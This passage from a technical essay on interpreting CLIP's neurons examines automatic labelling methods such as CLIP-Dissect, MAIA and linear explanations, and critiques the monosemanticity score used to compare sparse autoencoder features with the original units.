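The averaging also lowers the scores of multimodal neurons. Suppose five of the Spider-Man neuron's reference images show spiders and four show the word "spider". If a new photograph of a spider has a similarity of 0.7 to the photographs and 0.2 to the words, its average similarity is about 0.48. A neuron for bicycles and wedding cakes would produce a similar average, so the score doesn't distinguish between facets of one subject and unrelated subjects.

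People can also succeed at the original task without understanding what activates the unit, by recognising what the weakly activating images have in common and choosing the other test image.

A more recent human study, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), went beyond a choice between two images by asking participants to predict where in a new image a feature would be active and to describe what the feature represented. It analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people about features that sparse autoencoders found in six vision transformers, including CLIP. CLIP and the other three general-purpose models were consistently less interpretable than models of the same size trained on labelled images. This agrees with the earlier finding that CLIP has no clear advantage, but the study tested autoencoder features, not CLIP's own neurons.

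### Whether weak activations are noise

Someone who thinks most neurons stand for one idea could accept all of this and reply that weak activations don't matter. Neural networks are imprecise, and a small response to an irrelevant image may have no effect. Gandelsman and colleagues found that each MLP neuron has a significant effect on under 2% of images, which supports this reply. If that also holds for the multimodal neurons, it would be reasonable to judge them mainly by their strongest images.

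The weaker activations that Goh and colleagues labelled have a pattern, which noise should not have. The Trump neuron's response depends on how closely a person is associated with Trump, and the East Africa neuron's medium activations seem to be mostly about ethnicity.

A neuron's weak responses can follow a pattern without affecting the network's output. In CLIP's ResNets, no step after the last convolutional layer sets small values to zero, so a neuron that is a tenth as active contributes roughly a tenth as much to the output. At CLIP's maximum scale factor, an increase of 0.01 in a caption's similarity to the image multiplies the caption's odds by about 2.7. A small change in similarity can therefore have a large effect on the odds, but whether a typical weak activation changes the similarity by as much as 0.01 is an open question.

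Goh and colleagues also believe that CLIP uses some weak responses. They say the Trump neuron's weaker activation for Mike Pence helps represent him. Superposition gives a general reason to expect networks to use weak responses. In the example with dogs, guitars and lighthouses, neuron 1 responds only weakly to a lighthouse, but the network can't identify the lighthouse without that response.

The researchers found other neurons with secondary roles. A neuron that mainly responds to jails helps CLIP match images to the word "persecuted", and one that responds most to question marks helps with "curious". But these results come mainly from the weights connecting the neurons to captions, so they don't show how much the neurons contribute when only weakly active.

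A direct test would be to zero every activation below a threshold in RN50x4's last layer, then raise the threshold until CLIP's performance drops. ImageNet alone would be a poor measure, because a model could lose the ability to recognise Mike Pence and still classify dog breeds correctly. The test should include people and places that have no neuron of their own, since CLIP probably identifies them by combining weaker responses. If CLIP still recognised them as well with only the strongest activations left, the defender's reply would be largely right.

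That result would weaken the case that these neurons represent topics, though, because the main evidence for it is their weaker responses to Pence, breakfast and Michelle Obama. Someone who dismisses weak activations as noise when they don't fit the neuron's subject can't also count them as associations when they do.

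## What automatic labels can show about a neuron's meaning

ViT-B/32 alone has about 37,000 MLP neurons, far too many to name by hand, so researchers use software to give each neuron a short description. A description that fits the images that activate a neuron does not prove that the neuron has only one meaning. Many labeling methods select the best single description of whatever activates the neuron, so they return one even if the neuron mixes several concepts.

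### How CLIP-Dissect chooses a label

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP to label the neurons of other vision networks. The method needs a collection of images, which don't have to be annotated, and a list of possible labels, usually the 20,000 most common English words. It labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes.

CLIP first converts every image and every word into a vector. The method then builds a matrix P with a row for each image and a column for each word. The entry Pᵢⱼ is the dot product of image i's vector and word j's vector, so it is high when the word suits the image by CLIP's measure.

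Next, the method runs the same images through the network under study and records the neuron's activation on each one. A convolutional neuron has an activation at every position, so the method averages over positions. This gives a vector for the neuron with one number per image. Finally, the method compares this vector with each column of P and picks the word whose column matches best.

Cosine similarity works badly for this comparison, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng had the most success with a measure they call SoftWPMI, a soft version of weighted pointwise mutual information. The score for a word t is

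score(t) = Σ ln[ 1 + m(x) · (p(t|x) − 1) ] − λ · ln p(t)

The sum runs over all images x. p(t|x) is the probability CLIP gives the word t as the label for x, and these probabilities add up to 1 over all the words. The membership m(x) is the chance that x belongs to the set of images that represent the neuron's concept. It falls steadily from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all images outside the top hundred.

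If m(x) is 0, the image adds ln 1 = 0. If m(x) is 1, the image adds ln p(t|x). With ten such images, the sum is the logarithm of the product of their ten probabilities. If we treat the images as independent, that product is the probability that the word fits all ten.

The second term penalises words that would suit almost any neuron. To estimate p(t), the method takes the chance that t fits a neuron's whole set of images and averages it over all the neurons in the layer. The experiments set λ to 1.

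### How a mixture gets a single label

Take an invented neuron that fires fully on five pictures of ships and five of cars, and on nothing else. Let m(x) be 1 for these ten pictures, and leave out the λ term. Suppose CLIP gives "ship" a probability of 0.6 on each ship and 0.015 on each car, and gives "vehicle" 0.3 on all ten. (Real probabilities would be much smaller, because 20,000 words share the total.) The scores are

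ship: 5 ln 0.6 + 5 ln 0.015 ≈ −23.6

vehicle: 10 ln 0.3 ≈ −12.0

If the probabilities for "car" mirror those for "ship", "car" scores just as low. The neuron therefore gets the label "vehicle" and appears to represent one concept. The λ term would put "ship" ahead only if p(t) were about 100,000 times as high for "vehicle" as for "ship".

The formula multiplies probabilities, so a word that fits every image moderately well scores higher than one that fits half of them very well and the rest badly. "Vehicle" also covers trains, buses and tractors, which don't activate the neuron. But those pictures have a membership of 0, so they don't lower the word's score. A method can distinguish a neuron for vehicles from a neuron for ships and cars only if it takes into account vehicles that don't activate the neuron.

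### How well the labels fit

Oikarinen and Weng first tested their method on the 1,000 output neurons of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, whose meanings are known because each one stands for a class, such as a breed of dog. When the candidate labels were the class names, the method gave 95% of the neurons exactly the right label. It also gave the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons when the image collection contained no birds, using pictures of things like dolphins and dinosaurs.

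Each output neuron was trained to detect one class, so the test shows that the method can usually find a neuron's concept when there is only one. It doesn't show how the method labels a neuron that responds to a mixture of concepts.

Two evaluators judged the labels of 500 hidden neurons, 50 chosen at random from each of five layers in two networks. For each neuron, they saw the ten images that activated it most and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the label matched. With "yes" worth 1, "maybe" 0.5 and "no" 0, the average was 0.655. This is an average score, so it doesn't show that the labels were a good match for 65.5% of the neurons, as Oikarinen and Weng describe it. The evaluators could have produced the same average by answering "yes" for 31% of the neurons and "maybe" for the rest.

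The guidelines allowed "maybe" if about half of the images fitted the label, or if the label was accurate but too general. A neuron for ships and cars would therefore get half marks for "ship" and might get full marks for "vehicle", so we can't convert the average into a share of neurons with one meaning. The average does show that the labels carry real information, as does a later survey in which crowd workers rated the method's labels 3.57 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.61 for labels picked at random.

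Both networks were image classifiers rather than CLIP models. One classified objects in ImageNet and the other classified scenes in a dataset called Places365. Their training did much less than CLIP's to encourage a connection between a photograph of a thing and its written name, so their neurons may have been easier to label with a word for something visible.

### A cutoff for interpretable neurons

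The label's score can also help decide whether a neuron is interpretable. Oikarinen and Weng chose the lowest cutoff at which evaluators gave the neurons above it an average rating of at least 0.75. Those below it averaged 0.53. By this standard, 77.8% of neurons in the ImageNet network and 69.7% in the scene network were interpretable.

These figures are close to the 76% of CLIP neurons that Goh and colleagues judged interpretable, but the cutoff doesn't separate out polysemantic neurons, so a neuron for ships and cars could pass under the label "vehicle". A neuron with one simple meaning could also fail. For example, CLIP-Dissect missed that one neuron in an early layer of another network responds to white backgrounds.

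Oikarinen and Weng also tried two-word labels. For each neuron, they took the 100 best single words and searched for the best pair, joined into one text. They show results for two neurons and call them promising, but say the method still needs to become more consistent and use less computation.

However, joining the words may not capture a mixture, because CLIP compares the whole text with each image and may treat "ship car" as a description of a picture that contains both. For the invented neuron, we want a label that means "ship or car", which we could get by adding the two words' probabilities. These sum to 0.615 on every picture, so the score would be 10 ln 0.615, or about −4.9, well above the −12.0 for "vehicle". But adding another word can only raise the sum, so the method would also need a penalty for longer labels.

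### Using CLIP to label CLIP

If CLIP labels its own neurons, the reasoning is partly circular, as it would be with Gupta and Kumar's index. The score depends on an image's content only through that image's row of P. If CLIP gives two images the same vector, their rows are the same, so swapping the images can't change any neuron's label. So if CLIP confuses two concepts, the method can't distinguish a neuron that responds to one from a neuron that responds to the other, or to both.

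CLIP tends to confuse the concepts that are in dispute. Dollar signs written over a photograph can make CLIP label it "piggy bank". Suppose a neuron responded to piggy banks and, for an unrelated reason, to dollar signs. CLIP might well match both kinds of image with "piggy bank", and the neuron would seem to have a single subject.

Similarly, the label "spider" would match both the photographs and the written words that activate the Spider-Man neuron, but it wouldn't be independent evidence that they are facets of one concept.

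A neuron can also influence its own label if it belongs to the encoder that does the labelling. In the last convolutional layer of a CLIP ResNet, an active neuron contributes to the image's final vector. If it fires for images of ships and images of cars, it makes their vectors slightly more similar, so a single label is more likely to fit both. This effect is probably small because the layer has thousands of neurons.

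Gandelsman and colleagues also rely on CLIP's text vectors, as do Bu and Gandelsman, but that is easier to justify because both papers describe what a neuron adds to CLIP's own output. The circularity matters more when the label is supposed to show what the neuron detects.

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) judge a description of a neuron by having a model use it to predict the neuron's activations on new images, then measuring the correlation with the real activations. They argue that this model should differ from the one that wrote the description. If one model did both, the same error about a concept could affect the description and the predictions, so a wrong description could score well.

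Their main experiments used two different models from the SigLIP family, one to write and one to predict. They then repeated the test with CLIP as the predictor. The table shows the average correlations for neurons in the second-to-last layer of two networks:

| Network and source of the descriptions | SigLIP predicts | CLIP predicts | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ResNet-50, descriptions from SigLIP | 0.377 | 0.296 | 22% |
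| ImageNet ResNet-50, descriptions from CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.173 | 8% |
| Places365 ResNet-18, descriptions from SigLIP | 0.437 | 0.315 | 28% |
| Places365 ResNet-18, descriptions from CLIP-Dissect | 0.221 | 0.195 | 12% |

All the scores fell when the CLIP model made the predictions, probably because it is a weaker predictor. SigLIP's descriptions lost the most and CLIP-Dissect's lost the least, as we would expect if descriptions do better when a related model judges them. But the effect isn't large enough to explain SigLIP's whole advantage, since its descriptions still scored higher.

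Neither of the labelled networks was CLIP, so the experiment can't show how much worse the problem becomes when CLIP labels itself. Labelling with SigLIP instead might not solve the problem, because it also learned from images and captions and may have picked up many of the same associations.

### Descriptions with several parts

The descriptions in *Linear Explanations* can contain several concepts. Each one predicts a neuron's activation on an image x as a weighted sum:

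activation ≈ w₁ · p(ship|x) + w₂ · p(car|x) + …

SigLIP estimates each word's probability separately, instead of dividing a fixed total among the words as CLIP-Dissect does, so an image can have a high probability for both "ship" and "vehicle". The algorithm adds one concept at a time, up to ten, and stops when another would raise the correlation by 0.02 or less.

It fits the weights to images at every level of activation, including images that don't activate the neuron. The label "vehicle" would wrongly predict that the invented neuron responds to trains and buses, whereas a sum of "ship" and "car" would fit. Oikarinen and Weng used all the images because, when they removed neurons from an ImageNet ResNet-50 one at a time, the 100 images that activated a neuron most accounted for only about 1.5% of its total effect on the network's predictions.

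A single label can miss part of what a neuron responds to, as with neuron 136 in that network. The images that activate it most strongly relate to snow and skiing, but those that activate it more weakly mostly show dogs and similar animals. Earlier methods described only the snow. The two concepts may be related, though, because dogs pull sleds. Another neuron responds to military ships and aircraft, and to bald eagles. That could be an American theme or a coincidence, and a list of weighted words isn't enough to tell which.

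The number of concepts in a description can differ from the neuron's number of meanings, since overlapping concepts such as "dog" and "pet" might both appear. On average, SigLIP's descriptions contained 4.7 concepts for the ResNet-50 neurons but only 1.8 for MLP neurons in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that the transformer's neurons tend to be either quite clear or very hard to interpret. Both kinds get short descriptions, because a clear neuron needs only one concept and adding concepts does little to improve the fit for a neuron that is hard to interpret.

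The descriptions also leave most of a neuron's behaviour unexplained. In the ResNet-50, a typical correlation of 0.377 means that the description explains about 14% of the variance in a neuron's activations, while CLIP-Dissect's 0.187 means about 3.5%. A label can therefore match a neuron's top ten images and still predict its overall behaviour poorly. Oikarinen and Weng believe the correlations are low largely because many neurons have no simple explanation, though they acknowledge that better descriptions and a better predictor would help.

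Language-model researchers have gone further in giving neurons several labels. The method in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) collects 1,000 text passages that strongly activate a neuron, divides them into five clusters, and has a language model label each cluster. If the five labels are very different, the neuron counts as more polysemantic. One GPT-2 XL neuron that earlier work had labelled "possibly monosemantic" responded to quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles, among other things.

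The researchers checked the labels by generating new text to match them and measuring how often this text activated the neuron more than unrelated text did. Chance is 0.5. The average over a neuron's five labels was 0.65, and the best of the five averaged 0.85. With labels taken from other neurons, the average label scored 0.52, but the best of five still scored 0.65.

So most of the five labels describe the neuron only modestly well, and picking the best of several makes even irrelevant labels look informative. Anyone who gives a CLIP neuron five labels should run the same control before concluding that it has five meanings.

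Estimates of the number of meanings also vary widely. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of about 4.5 to 5.5 per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, but only 2.2 to 2.5 in two smaller language models. Its system writes one broad description, breaks it into parts and groups the parts by similarity. It then tests and rewords the resulting descriptions, but this left the number of meanings unchanged. The count may therefore depend as much on how the system writes the first description and groups its parts as on the neuron.

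### Testing labels with new images

Researchers can also test a label by giving it to an image generator. *CoSy* (2024) compares the neuron's response to the generated images with its response to a control set of ordinary images. One of its scores is the chance that a generated image activates the neuron more than a control image does.

A high score is good evidence that a neuron responds to the thing named, but no evidence that it responds to nothing else. For the neuron that responds to ships and cars, the label "ship" would score close to 1, because nearly every generated ship would beat the controls. If half of the pictures generated for "vehicle" show ships or cars, and the other half do no better than the controls, "vehicle" would score about 0.75. The lower score correctly indicates that "vehicle" is too broad, but "ship" scores higher even though it leaves out the neuron's response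 to cars.

Keeping the scores of several candidate labels would help show whether a neuron responds to a mixture of concepts. In *LINE* (2026), a language model proposes descriptions over several rounds, and the method records their scores. If "ship" and "car" both scored near the top and "train" scored near the bottom, researchers could see a mixture that they would miss if they kept only the winning label.

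*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant experiment for CLIP. Its system, MAIA, uses GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, to plan and run experiments on a neuron. MAIA can look up the 15 ImageNet images that activate the neuron most, generate new pictures, and edit a picture to change one thing. For example, it can replace a bow tie with a plain shirt and check whether the activation falls. Its instructions are to list every concept if it finds more than one.

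The researchers ran MAIA on 100 units from a CLIP ResNet-50, as well as on two other networks. They compared its labels with those of CLIP-Dissect and of eight interpretability researchers, who used the same tools on a quarter of the units. For each label, one copy of GPT-4 picked seven image descriptions that should activate the unit and seven that should not, from a pool based on labels from several sources. An image generator then drew them. The table gives the average activation for the matching pictures, followed by that for the neutral ones:

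| Part of the CLIP ResNet-50 | MAIA | CLIP-Dissect | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block (10 units) | 2.10 / 2.07 | 2.34 / 1.82 | 1.65 / 2.15 |
| Second block (20 units) | 2.78 / 2.39 | 2.61 / 1.91 | 2.22 / 2.81 |
| Third block (30 units) | 2.27 / 1.70 | 2.33 / 1.45 | 2.41 / 1.96 |
| Fourth block (40 units) | 4.90 / 1.39 | 4.75 / 1.36 | 4.92 / 1.29 |

In the fourth block, where Goh and colleagues found their multimodal neurons, pictures that matched a unit's label activated it at least three times as strongly as neutral pictures did. In the first two blocks, matching pictures activated the units less strongly than neutral ones, but the researchers labelled only seven or eight units there.

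CLIP-Dissect did about as well as MAIA and the researchers in the fourth block, even though it used CLIP to label CLIP. The circularity evidently doesn't prevent it from finding something that activates a unit. It could still make CLIP-Dissect miss a second meaning, and this test often wouldn't reveal the omission. If a unit responds to trains and dogs but its label mentions only trains, pictures of dogs will count as neutral and lower the label's score, but the pool will probably include them only if another label mentioned dogs.

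Rott Shaham and colleagues also asked people to use the descriptions. Participants read a description of a unit and chose which of four sets of ImageNet images activated it strongly, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table shows how often they were right:

| Network | MAIA's descriptions | Researchers' descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, trained on ImageNet | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels | 67.4% | 81.2% |
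| CLIP ResNet-50 | 65.2% | 69.6% |

Even experts who could run their own experiments had more trouble describing CLIP's units than those of the other networks. CLIP's units might mix more concepts or respond to subjects that are rare in ImageNet.

Another result gives the second explanation some support. When MAIA could use only ImageNet images, its labels for the CLIP units were poor, with an average activation of 2.34 for matching pictures and 1.90 for neutral ones. When it could generate pictures, the averages were 3.62 and 1.75. The same change made little difference for ResNet-152, which was trained on ImageNet. A CLIP neuron's top ImageNet images therefore seem an unusually poor guide to what activates it, which is a problem for any method that bases its labels on them.

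MAIA could also miss a neuron's second meaning. It is instructed to change its hypotheses only if new images activate the neuron more strongly than earlier ones did, so it could overlook a second subject that activates the neuron less. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that it sometimes generates one image that strongly activates the neuron, stops experimenting and gives a label that is too specific.

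The researchers tested MAIA on artificial neurons with known meanings, including some that respond to either of two concepts, such as dogs or cars. Human judges chose which of two descriptions better matched each neuron's known meaning. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of MILAN, an earlier system trained to caption top images, in 73% of comparisons, and to the researchers' own in 53%. But these figures combine all kinds of artificial neurons, so they don't show how often MAIA found both concepts in a two-concept neuron. Some of the pairs, such as dogs and horses, could also be seen as a single topic.

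Finding that rate for CLIP would be fairly easy. Researchers could choose pairs of CLIP neurons with clear but unrelated subjects, add their activations together, and see how often MAIA's descriptions include both subjects. Suppose MAIA detected 60% of these artificial mixtures, produced no false positives, and found several meanings in 12% of real neurons. The true share of neurons with several meanings would then be about 20% (0.12 / 0.6), if real mixtures are as easy to detect as artificial ones.

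The cost wouldn't be a serious obstacle. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that describing 100 ResNet-50 neurons with MAIA, using GPT-4o, cost about $65. At that rate, describing all 2,560 neurons in the last convolutional layer of RN50x4 would cost about $1,700.

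## Sparse autoencoder features compared with units of the same encoder

Some researchers expect a network to represent each concept as a direction in a layer's activation space. A neuron is only one axis of that space, so they think neurons are the wrong units to examine. This view builds on the superposition hypothesis and would explain why Goh and colleagues found no San Francisco neuron in CLIP.

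Goh and colleagues judged 76% of the neurons they sampled in CLIP's last convolutional layer interpretable. For that layer, it is therefore hard to accept the claim in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) that superposition makes a network's original axes "fundamentally uninterpretable". A more modest claim, that the directions a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds in a layer have clearer meanings than the layer's own units, is easier to test.

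### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

An SAE converts a layer's activation vector v into a list of feature activations z, then tries to rebuild v from that list:

z = σ( E(v − b) )

v̂ = Dz + b

The matrix E is the encoder, the matrix D is the decoder, and b is a learned offset. Each entry of z is the activation of one SAE feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. Training reduces the squared distance between v and the rebuilt vector v̂.

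SAEs are trained to use only a few features for each image, because the features would otherwise be less likely to specialise. The simplest SAEs do this with a ReLU for σ and a penalty on the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. A TopK SAE instead keeps the K largest activations for each image and sets the rest to zero. The BatchTopK variant applies the limit to a whole batch of images, so some images can use more than K features and others fewer.

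In the earlier example of dogs, guitars and lighthouses, comparing the neurons' activations with each subject's direction identified the dog, even though each neuron responded to two subjects. An SAE that had learned these directions would also identify the dog. With K = 1, only the dog feature would stay active, and multiplying its direction by its activation of 1 would reproduce the neurons' values of 0.71 and 0.71.

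A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions, and it is trained only to reconstruct its input accurately from few features. This training doesn't reward features that people can understand, so only experiments can show whether the features have clear meanings.

The expansion factor is the number of features divided by the length of v. For a vector of 768 numbers, an SAE with an expansion factor of 1 has 768 features, and one with a factor of 64 has 49,152.

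A Matryoshka SAE arranges its features in nested groups, each containing the one before it. For example, four groups might contain 6.25%, 18.75%, 43.75% and 100% of the features. Each group must reconstruct the vector using only its own features. Because the first group has few features, it tends to learn broad concepts, while the features added in later groups capture the details.

### A score based on image similarity

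Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) made the main comparison for CLIP in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. Using ImageNet images, they trained SAEs on the class token of CLIP's ViT-L/14 after four different layers and on the encoder's final output. In most experiments K was 20, and the expansion factor ranged from 1 to 64.

To compare units, they introduced the monosemanticity score, or MS. It first rescales each unit's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. A separate vision model, usually DINOv2, then judges how similar the images are. If aₙ is the rescaled activation for image n, and sₙₘ is the cosine similarity between DINOv2's vectors for images n and m, the score is

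MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

Both sums run over all pairs of different images. A pair has a weight of 1 if both images activate the unit as much as possible, and 0 if either has the lowest activation. The score is therefore an average similarity, weighted toward the images that activate the unit most. It needs no cutoff, unlike a method that uses only the top 10 or 100 images.

The paper's first version printed a different formula, which divided by the number of pairs instead of their total weight. Under that formula, a feature active on only 10 of 1,000 images could not score above about 0.0001, even if the ten images were identical. Both versions report the same scores, some as high as 1.00, so the researchers almost certainly divided by the total weight both times and misprinted the formula in the first version. A later study used the misprinted formula.

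### Scores for CLIP

The table shows results for the original units and for SAEs with the same number of features as the layer has units:

| Where in CLIP | Best original unit | Best BatchTopK feature | Best Matryoshka feature | Average Matryoshka feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 11 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| Layer 17 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Layer 22 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
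| Layer 23 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| Final output | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.16 |

The best SAE features score far higher than the best original units. The SAEs in the table are no wider than the layers, so having more units can't explain the gap. At the final output, about 90% of the equal-width Matryoshka features score higher than the original units. Most features still score far below the best one, as the last column shows.

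With an expansion factor of 64, the best score reached 1.00 everywhere. This is weaker evidence of monosemanticity than it appears, partly because a wider SAE has more chances to produce an extreme score. At the final output, the widest Matryoshka SAE has 49,152 features, with only about 22 active for a typical image. The average feature is therefore active on about 23 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Some are presumably active on only two or three, and a feature active on just two nearly identical photographs would score 1.00.

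The lowest scores support this explanation. The same SAE has a feature that scores −0.12, so the images that activate it are less alike than images picked at random. This could easily happen with two or three images but is unlikely with hundreds. The SAE's average score, which is a better guide to the SAE as a whole, was 0.13, lower than the equal-width SAE's average.

The limit on active features has a large effect. The first version's appendix gives these results for SAEs trained on the final output:

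| Features allowed per image (K) | Variance rebuilt | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 | 0.69 |

With K = 20, the SAE leaves out about a third of the variance in CLIP's output. Pach and colleagues consider this a reasonable compromise, but it means the features capture only part of what the layer's original units contain.

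SAE features can lose information that is useful for classification. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, trained classifiers to recognise 100 kinds of object from a smaller CLIP model's vectors, or from SAE features of those vectors. Accuracy was 89.8% with the original vectors. SAEs with K = 10 rebuilt about 70% of the variance, and accuracy with their features was only 56% to 72%. With K = 64, they rebuilt about 90% of the variance, and accuracy rose to 87% or 88%. SAEs for another encoder, DINOv3, also rebuilt about 70% of the variance but lost only about three points of accuracy, so a large loss isn't inevitable at that level of reconstruction.

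### Whether people agree with the score

Pach and colleagues also tested the score against human judgement. In each of 1,000 questions, crowd workers saw two grids, each showing the 16 images that most activated one unit, and chose the grid whose images looked more similar and focused on the same thing. Three of the 71 workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. The units came from CLIP's final output and from SAEs trained on CLIP or SigLIP.

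People agreed with the score 82.8% of the time, assuming that the gaps between paired scores are spread evenly from 0 to 0.9. The first version gave 79.0%. Agreement was 56.6%, little better than guessing, when the gap was under 0.1, and 100% when it was over 0.8. The first version's text gave 93.5% for gaps over 0.8.

So a very high score seems to identify units with coherent top images. More typical differences in score are harder for people to see. At the final output, an average equal-width Matryoshka feature scores 0.16 and an average original unit scores 0.01. For gaps of this size, between 0.1 and 0.2, people agreed with the score only 66% of the time.

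The study didn't report separate results for pairs that included an original unit, which would have been the most direct human test of whether SAE features are clearer. It also tested only part of what the score measures, because people saw the 16 images that activated each unit most strongly, while the score uses every image that activates the unit.

### Why the original units all score 0.01

The best and worst original units both score 0.01, which is odd. At the final output, the original units' average score is 0.0135, with a standard deviation of only 0.0002. Even if most of these units were hard to interpret, we would expect some to be clearer than others.

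The rescaling probably explains this result. These units are residual-stream coordinates or, at the final output, entries of CLIP's image vector, and they can be negative as well as positive. If a coordinate's values range from −10 to 10, an image with a value of 0 gets a rescaled activation of 0.5. Almost every image therefore has a substantial weight, and the score is close to the average similarity of two images picked at random. An SAE feature is exactly 0 for most images, and those images still have no weight after rescaling.

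The results with a different comparison model fit this explanation. When Pach and colleagues compared the images with a smaller CLIP model instead of DINOv2, the original units scored about 0.48. Filus and Pokuciński found that the vectors a CLIP model of that size gives to different photographs have an average similarity of 0.52. In both cases, the original units seem to score about the same as a random pair of images.

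An invented example shows how large the effect can be. In a set of 1,000 images, 10 show koalas. Any two koala images have a similarity of 0.9, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.01. The first unit has a rescaled activation of 1 on the koala images and 0 on the rest. Only the 45 pairs of koala images have any weight, so the unit scores 0.90.

The second unit also has a rescaled activation of 1 on the koalas, but it is at 0 on one other image and at 0.5 on the remaining 989. The 45 koala pairs still have a total weight of 45, but all the other pairs now have a total weight of 127,086.5. The score is

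(45 × 0.9 + 127,086.5 × 0.01) / (45 + 127,086.5) ≈ 0.01

The two units have the same top ten images, so anyone who looked only at those would call both of them koala detectors.

If the 0.5 means that the second unit is half as active on 989 unrelated images, its low score is justified. The unit isn't monosemantic, because most of the images that activate it don't show koalas. But if 0.5 is where zero falls after rescaling, the unit isn't active on those images, and its score is low only because it can take negative values.

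With 50,000 images, the top images of such a unit barely affect its score. If 50 koala images activated it at 1 and nearly all others at 0.5, the koalas would raise the score by less than 0.00001. We therefore can't treat the gap between 0.01 and 0.82 as a difference in how clear the meanings are. At least part of it arises because SAE features are inactive on most images, as their training requires.

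The original units in this comparison have the least reason to be individually meaningful. No non-linearity singles out the coordinates of the residual stream, and applying the same rotation to CLIP's final image and text vectors would change their coordinates but not their similarities. A low score for these coordinates is therefore poor evidence against the monosemanticity of the ResNet channels that Goh and colleagues studied, or the MLP neurons that Gandelsman and colleagues studied.

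Some evidence still suggests that the coordinates mix subjects. Pach and colleagues show one whose top images range from mobile phones to rulers. Bağcı and colleagues also found low similarity scores for the original units of DINOv2 and SigLIP 2. Those scores use only a unit's strongest images, so negative values don't lower them, but those units weren't neurons in the stricter sense either.

### Narrow concepts and similar pictures

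The score is also higher for narrow concepts than for broad ones. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on photographs of plants and animals, with five nested groups of features sized to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the dataset. The average score rose from 0.06 in the first group to 0.24 in the last.

They then compared each feature's top 16 images in pairs and measured how far down the tree of species the two images still shared a branch. The average depth was 3.33 for features in the first group, 2.92 in the second and 4.06 in the last, so features in the last group tended to cover a narrower range of species. A feature for owls would presumably score higher than one for birds, even though "bird" is also a single concept.

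Multimodal units are at a further disadvantage. DINOv2 learned from images without text, so its training gave it no direct reason to place a photograph of a spider near the printed word "spider". Suppose a feature responds equally to five photographs and five images of the word. If images of the same kind have a similarity of 0.7 and a photograph and a word have a similarity of 0.05, the score is

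(20 × 0.7 + 25 × 0.05) / 45 ≈ 0.34

If an SAE gave the photographs and the words separate features, each feature would score 0.7. Splitting the Spider-Man neuron into its facets would therefore count as an improvement, even though the combination of facets is what made that neuron interesting. This probably had little effect on the published results, because ImageNet contains few pictures of written names. For the same reason, the comparison provides little evidence about multimodal units.

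### The effect of the judge

The size of the SAE's advantage depends on which model compares the images. At the final output, the equal-width Matryoshka features have an average score of 0.16 with DINOv2, about twelve times the original units' 0.0135. With CLIP, the averages are 0.59 and 0.48, which looks like a much smaller improvement.

Most of this discrepancy comes from the different starting points. CLIP gives even unrelated photographs fairly similar vectors, which leaves less room for improvement. The gain covers about 15% of the distance from the original units' score to a perfect score of 1 with DINOv2, and about 21% with CLIP. The features respond to more similar images than the original units do, whether similarity is measured with DINOv2 or CLIP, but a ratio such as "twelve times" is of very little use for judging the size of the improvement.

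Filus and Pokuciński use the SAE itself to compare images, so they don't need an outside judge. They list each image's active features, counting a feature as active if its activation is above its average during training. The similarity of two images is the number of active features they share divided by the number active for at least one of them. If one image activates features 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another activates 1, 2, 5 and 6, they share two out of six, so their similarity is 0.33. A feature's score is the average similarity of the images that activate it.

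In SAEs trained on CLIP, this score's correlation with MS across individual features ranged from 0.22 (BatchTopK with K = 10) to 0.90 (BatchTopK with K = 64). At least one of the two scores must therefore be a poor measure of monosemanticity in some SAEs.

The new score has its own weaknesses. If a few features were active on most images, all images would look more alike. The score also relies on the other features having reasonably clear meanings, which is part of what needs testing.

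To see which score was more useful, Filus and Pokuciński trained a classifier on each SAE's features, zeroed the features most important for one class, and measured how much the accuracy for that class fell. Across the 18 CLIP SAEs, an SAE's average score on the new measure correlated with the fall in accuracy at 0.86 when four features were zeroed, compared with 0.65 for MS. When 32 were zeroed, neither score correlated significantly with the fall.

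K may partly explain these correlations. A small K tends to raise the scores, and it concentrates the information about a class in fewer features, so removing a few does more damage. The experiment compared SAEs only with each other, so it can't show whether their features have clearer meanings than CLIP's neurons.

### A test based on prediction

Chiaburu and colleagues used a prediction test like the one in Oikarinen and Weng's *Linear Explanations*. They divided images into 16 squares and had LLaVA write a caption for each square. The language model Gemma read the captions and activations for five images that strongly activated a unit, and wrote a description of what the unit responds to. It then used the description to predict the unit's activations on ten more images, five that strongly activated the unit and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and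 real activations.

This test has an advantage over MS for comparing SAE features with original units, because a unit can score well without being inactive on most images. Its moderate activations help its score if a description can capture their pattern. However, the captions may leave out visual details, and a polysemantic unit could still score well if its description lists two subjects.

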